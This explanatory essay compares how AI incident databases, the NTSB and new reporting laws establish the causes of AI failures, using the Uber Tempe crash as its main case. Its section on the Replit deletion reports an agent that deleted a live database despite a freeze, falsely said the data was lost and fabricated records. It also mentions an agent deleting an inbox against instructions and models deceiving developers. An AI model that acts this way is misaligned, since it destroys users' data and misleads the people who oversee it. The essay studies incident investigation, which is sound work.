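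The collections define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD calls an event an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a hazard. If the developer in the invented case had stopped the agent just before it deleted app/settings.old, the near miss would be an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition but only a hazard under the OECD's.

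The OECD's definition also includes a claim about cause, and its monitor relies on press reports to assess that claim. The AI Incident Database requires only an allegation. MIT's categories come from a catalogue designed for considering future risks, and Sidhu and colleagues ask how well such categories fit past events.

It is unclear what counts as one incident. GPT-4o's flattery could count as a single incident or as a separate incident for each person it harmed. The AI Incident Database groups similar cases as "variants" if they have the same causes, harms and AI system, so an editor must decide what the causes were before applying that rule.

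News reports are a biased sample of AI failures because they seldom cover those that nobody notices or that a company fixes quietly. Companies' automatic monitors also miss many failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Inferring a technical cause from the news

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, or systems of labels, because its editors expect reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. Some describe the harm, while Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) deals most directly with causes. Pittaras and McGregor proposed GMF in 2023 in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. They accepted that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident and tried to make the best use of what outsiders do know.

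Incident reports nearly always make clear the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, but they usually leave out the technology it used and how that technology failed. An editor infers the technology from the reports, general technical knowledge, and the technology used in earlier incidents with the same goal. The editor then looks up incidents involving the same technology to infer the likely technical failures.

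Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the method on a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, and Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". The system's goal was obviously translation. According to one report, Facebook was moving to neural networks for translation, and according to another, Arabic is hard to translate because it has many dialects. A search for similar incidents found gender bias in Google Translate and a racial slur produced by a Chinese app. From the reports and these similar incidents, the editor inferred that the technical failures were limited training data and distributional bias, which is a skew in the data the system learned from.

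Both are sensible guesses, but nobody in this process saw Facebook's training data or ran the phrase through the software again. A fault in another component, such as the step that identifies the dialect, might have produced the same translation. The reports about dialects also fit that explanation.

GMF records some of this uncertainty. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, an editor marks a failure "known" if it almost certainly contributed to the incident and "potential" if it probably did. The editor can attach the passages from the reports that support the label and explain the reasoning in a comment. Pittaras and McGregor's annotators marked 51% of their labels "potential" in the first 41 incidents they labelled, which were about 12% of the database at the time.

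"Known" describes the editor's confidence, not whether anyone investigated. Neither level covers a cause that is possible but improbable, which an investigator might still need to rule out.

The early incidents have an average of 3.78 technical failure labels each, which don't show how the failures relate. Two potential failures might be alternatives, only one of which occurred, or they might have acted together. Pittaras and McGregor give an example of failures acting together, in which engineers can't diagnose a biased model because its workings are opaque. An editor can explain the relationship in a comment, but someone who only counts labels won't see it.

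When editors use earlier cases as a guide, their labels also become less independent. Suppose an editor wrongly attributes one translation error to limited training data. Later editors who look up that case may be more likely to choose the same label, so the labels on ten translation incidents could rest largely on one early judgment.

A major advantage of the method is its speed. Annotators took 20 to 30 minutes to label an incident when they also had to create new labels, and they estimated 3 to 5 minutes once suitable labels existed. At that rate, a few people can label hundreds of incidents.

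### The Tempe crash as a database entry

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* describes the Uber crash in one sentence and links to 25 press reports. Software has also given it labels from MIT's taxonomies. These put the crash under "lack of capability or robustness", list the AI as the main cause, and classify the outcome as unintentional and the timing as after deployment. Even the last label is debatable, because Uber was still testing the system, although on public roads.

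The press reports contain more detail than the labels. Some describe a software fault, several report that the employee was watching television on a phone, and one explains that the software made no allowance for jaywalkers. They also contain mistakes. The first report in the list places Herzberg at a crosswalk, but the nearest one was 380 feet away.

Some early explanations were wrong too. Fortune (2018) reported the day after the crash that the local police chief thought Uber was probably not at fault. The chief had watched video from the car and concluded that a collision would have been hard to avoid, because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway".

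### The Tempe crash as the NTSB explained it

The National Transportation Safety Board is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) appeared 20 months after the crash. The investigators had the car's logs and video, and checked the logged speeds and movements against separate recorders that Volvo had built into the car.

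The video made the road look darker than it was. Herzberg becomes visible in the recording only about two seconds before the impact. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car along the road at the same hour, while an officer in dark clothes stood with a bicycle on Herzberg's likely path. The officer driving could see the other officer from 637 feet away. In the archaeologists' terms, the camera was a formation process that had altered the trace before the police chief saw it.

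The logs showed that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
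| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement, even though she was steadily crossing the road.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

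The car came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Both companies thought the two systems were incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its braking switched on, each varying how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a test on a closed track with a dummy and a bicycle gave similar results.

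Uber also simulated the crash with software it had revised afterward, and the simulated car braked in time. This works like an edited rerun, except that Uber had changed several features at once. The result shows that better software could have prevented the crash, but not which change would have been enough.

The employee told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators note unusual events. The tablet's log showed no such activity. Records from a video service showed that her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and a camera inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time it was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

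Investigators then looked at why Uber had relied so heavily on one person. Until a few months earlier, two people had ridden in each car. The company's cameras could have revealed phone use, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Uber had no safety division, even though its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators often encountered jaywalkers.

| Cause or contributing factor | Main evidence | Does the MIT label include it? |
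|---|---|---|
| The software misclassified Herzberg and lost track of her movement | System logs | Yes, in general terms |
| Uber limited emergency braking | Design information from Uber | No |
| Uber's system switched off Volvo's braking | Design information and simulations | No |
| The employee was watching her phone | Video, phone records and tablet log | No |
| Uber removed the second employee and rarely checked on the first | Interviews and company records | No |
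| Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk, possibly impaired by drugs | Logs and blood tests | No |
| Arizona supervised testing too little | State rules | No |

The NTSB gave the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The MIT label gives the AI as the cause instead. Neither choice follows from the evidence alone, because an attentive driver, better tracking or Volvo's braking would each probably have prevented the death. Which cause comes first depends on what the reader wants to fix. Someone who had only the label would work on the software and might leave one bored employee to monitor the next test car.

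The NTSB also stated what it had ruled out, including fatigue, inexperience and mechanical faults, and what it couldn't determine, such as whether Herzberg had failed to see the car or had expected it to brake.

### The Replit deletion

No agency with the powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates failures of coding agents. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by giving instructions to an AI, deleted a live database although its user had told it to change nothing. AI Investigations, a website for people who investigate such incidents, reports that the agent then falsely claimed the data could not be restored, and that it fabricated records. Nobody has published a formal investigation, and the public account rests largely on the user's posts and the agent's own statements.

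That record leaves several rival explanations open for each thing the agent did.

| What needs explaining | Rival explanations | Evidence that could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted data during the freeze | It no longer had the instruction; it misjudged what the instruction covered; it ignored the instruction | The exact input before the command, and reruns from that point |
| It chose a live database | It took the database for a test copy; it knew the database was live | The connection details and results it had received |
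| It said the data was lost for good | It knew nothing about the backups; it tried to restore the data and failed; it knew the claim was false | Its instructions about backups, and a log of any attempt |
| It fabricated records | It was filling gaps in a task; it was hiding the damage | The time of each record and the request before it |

The agent's explanations can't settle these questions. If the user asks why it ignored the freeze, the question itself mentions the instruction, so an agent that had lost it might apologise for ignoring it almost as readily as one that had ignored it. If the probability of an apology were, say, 0.8 for an agent that had lost the instruction and 0.9 for one that had ignored it, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1 in favour of ignoring. AI Investigations treats such statements as "artifacts, not testimony" and advises securing the evidence before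 asking an agent for its reasons.

It also advises against shutting the agent down immediately, because this can destroy the evidence of what it was doing. Responders should first revoke the agent's credentials, then disconnect it, suspend it, and finally end the process. The fabricated records raise the same doubt as the transcripts that OpenAI's agents altered, because the agent may have written to other records too.

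Even without a transcript, it is clear that one cause was the agent's permissions, which let it delete a live database during a freeze. Blocking such commands in the software would have prevented the loss, whichever explanation in the first row is correct.

A similar case in February 2026 shows how a plausible cause can become accepted without being tested. An agent called OpenClaw deleted much of a Meta alignment director's inbox, even though the director had told it not to act. Most accounts blame compaction, because the summary it produced could have left out the instruction. But according to AI Investigations, this explanation is the operator's reconstruction, and nobody else has examined the evidence.

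### Which evidence to keep

Ezell and colleagues proposed a framework of system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors to fill such gaps. It adapts an aviation method that traces an accident from the crew's errors, through their working conditions and supervision, to the organisation above them. For an AI agent, system factors include the training data, the training method, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors include the task, the available tools and the information the agent received.

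Ezell and colleagues classify cognitive errors by the stage at which they occur. In the Replit case, the agent made an error of observation if it overlooked the code freeze, an error of understanding if it misjudged the freeze's scope, and an error of decision if it chose to disregard the freeze. Each error suggests a different fix, but the public record doesn't show which one occurred.

A few broad labels can hide differences between causes. Ezell and colleagues take an example from *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), in which the same self-driving car has two accidents, one after braking unexpectedly and the other after misidentifying a stop sign. A database might record the same harm and the same technical cause for both. The AI Incident Database attributes a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to distributional bias, but fuller records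 might show whether the company's instructions to human raters produced that bias.

The proposal separates what a report should contain from what a company should keep for investigators. A report should identify the exact model version, its settings and the tools it used, with any logs redacted to protect users. The company should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and other code around the model. The company should also record what changed in each version, what permissions the agent had, and the state of its tools before, during and after the incident. For the Replit deletion, the state of the tools would include the contents of the database and the status of its backups.

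Keeping full logs forever would be expensive and would put users' private information at risk. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them for an initial period and extending it if someone reports an incident. They would also keep logs longer where mistakes could do more damage, for instance when an agent handles money. But the extension helps only if someone notices the problem before the logs are deleted. Anthropic found the fourth attack by one of its models seven months after it happened, by which time a 30-day rule would have erased the transcript.

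Some customers have agreements under which the company stores nothing, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered personal details from supposedly anonymous data, so removing names doesn't fully solve the privacy problem. Companies may also hesitate to record what went wrong when they don't know how a court might use it.

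Better records alone wouldn't be enough to determine which explanation is correct. AI Investigations notes that the framework lists causal factors and the data needed to study them but doesn't cover how to compare competing hypotheses. An investigator could fill in every category and still not know whether the agent had misunderstood the freeze or ignored it.

### Drawing a fault tree

A fault tree shows how causes relate to each other, which GMF's list of labels doesn't do. The analyst puts the harm at the top and asks what could have produced it, then repeats the question for each answer. An AND gate joins conditions that were all necessary, and an OR gate joins alternatives, any of which would have been enough. Sidhu and colleagues describe how Simon Mylius demonstrated the technique on AI incidents in 2024, using language models to propose causes from incident reports.

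For the Tempe crash, an AND gate would join three conditions: Uber's software didn't brake in time, the employee didn't intervene, and Volvo's braking system was switched off. For the Replit deletion, an AND gate would join the agent's decision to run the command with its permission to do so. An OR gate below the decision would list the competing explanations: the instruction was lost, misjudged or ignored.

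The tree also shows how a company's choices can make a rare failure much more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software fails to react to one crossing pedestrian in 1,000 and an attentive driver misses one in 100. If these failures are independent, both happen in one crossing in 100,000. If the driver is often looking at a phone and misses one in three, both happen in one crossing in 3,000, so the risk is about 33 times as high with the same software.

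But the failures may not be independent. Software that works well most of the time makes people less watchful. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and considers it a typical reason for distraction like the driver's. A fault tree that treated the software and the driver as unrelated would omit this link.

A language model that builds a tree of causes from press reports has only the evidence in those reports. It may suggest a cause that a human editor overlooked, but it can also fill a branch with causes that merely sound plausible. The tree is best used as a list of hypotheses, each with a note naming the record that could test it.

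### What the law requires

Laws can require companies to report information they wouldn't volunteer. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days in most other cases. In June 2026, AI Investigations listed Article 73 as applying from 2 August 2026.

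A company must investigate the incident without altering the evidence, but neither the article nor the draft guidance explains how to investigate. Sidhu and colleagues report that, under the European Commission's template, a company initially states only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves firm conclusions to a final report. That is sensible, given how little the Tempe police chief understood on the first day. But the template gives little guidance on how to confirm the likely cause.

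Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, in effect since August 2025, signatories that develop the most capable general-purpose models are expected to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root causes. As with Article 73, the quality of these reports depends largely on how thoroughly the company investigates itself.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four kinds of event:

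- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce it. New York has adopted the same definition. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not count as loss of control under this law, regardless of how little control OpenAI had over its agents.

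The item about deception requires a company to explain a model's behaviour before knowing whether the behaviour must be reported. If a model hides something from its developer, the company has to decide whether the model was evading oversight or had made a mistake. Anthropic took about six weeks to withdraw its first explanation of the attacks by Claude. With a 15-day deadline, an honest company could reach the less alarming conclusion first and report nothing.

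A better rule might require a report whenever the evidence can't yet exclude deception as an explanation. The company would list its remaining hypotheses and the evidence it had preserved, and send an update when it had tested the hypotheses. None of these laws requires such a list, or a statement of how many reruns a conclusion is based on.

The OECD's voluntary reporting framework covers causes in more detail. It has 29 criteria, and reporters can indicate whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether overreliance, misuse or human error played a part. But like the taxonomies, it doesn't include a method for finding the cause.

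### How the databases compare with the historical sciences

An entry in an AI incident database usually records only the explanations that someone accepted. Geologists, by contrast, wrote down six explanations for the dinosaurs' extinction before they had good evidence for any of them, so later researchers knew what they had to rule out. The NTSB's list of excluded causes is closer to the geologists' practice, because readers can see that investigators considered fatigue and rejected it.

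Archaeologists also record what is missing and ask whether it should have survived. Editors of the AI Incident Database do something similar for dates. They leave a date blank if the sources don't give it, and a separate field shows whether they estimated it. GMF's "potential" label marks a cause as uncertain, but it doesn't show whether the record that would settle it was private, deleted or never made. This matters because a regulator could obtain a private log but not a deleted one.

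A database entry is easier to revise than a journal article. Incident 4 has a public history and gained new press reports until at least 2022. Yet its 25 reports don't include the NTSB's final report, and the summary of the first article still places Herzberg at a crosswalk. The NTSB revised its own account more clearly. According to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, the agency first found that the system detected Herzberg about 6 seconds before impact and determined that emergency braking was needed at 1.3 seconds. The final report changed these figures to 5.6 and 1.2 seconds and explained Uber's one-second delay in detail.

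### The case for counting uncertain causes

AI incident databases can be useful even when they don't establish exactly why each system failed. A developer about to release a translation system, for example, may only need to know what has gone wrong with others. Comparing many incidents may also reveal patterns that aren't visible in single cases, just as palaeontologists could detect the Lilliput effect, the shrinking of animals after mass extinctions, only by comparing vast numbers of fossils.

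Incident labels can correctly show where a cause is more common even when many individual labels are wrong. Suppose that poor training data contributed to 30% of translation incidents and 10% of driving incidents, and that in both groups editors recognise it in 80% of the cases where it was present and wrongly assign it in 20% of the others. They would label 38% of the translation incidents (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) and 26% of the driving incidents. Only about 63% of the labelled translation cases would be correct, so a single label is weak evidence, but the comparison still correctly shows that the problem is more common in translation.

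The comparison works only if editors make similar mistakes in both groups. If they wrongly assigned the label to 40% of the driving incidents without the problem, perhaps because they copied it from earlier entries, they would label 44% of all driving incidents. The problem would then appear more common in driving than in the other group. Adding more incidents would make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

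The AI Incident Database lists generalisation failure, the inability to handle new situations, as a known cause of 68 incidents, more than any other technical failure. It lists driving as the system's goal in 37 incidents and chatbots in 18. These counts depend on what journalists reported and which incidents editors had labelled, as well as on what went wrong, and none of the database's taxonomies covers all of its incidents.

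GMF covers only technical failures, so the totals leave out organisational causes. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledged that incidents have such causes too, and planned to bring in people with other expertise. Until the form has a place for staffing decisions, researchers can't use it to count how often companies remove a second safety operator, however many incidents are entered.

The NTSB's aviation accident database lets people search by aircraft, weather or phase of flight, and the agency adds its report to each record when the investigation ends. AI incident databases could also attach reports for the few incidents that someone has investigated thoroughly. Editors could then compare their labels with the investigators' findings and measure how often a "known" cause is wrong.
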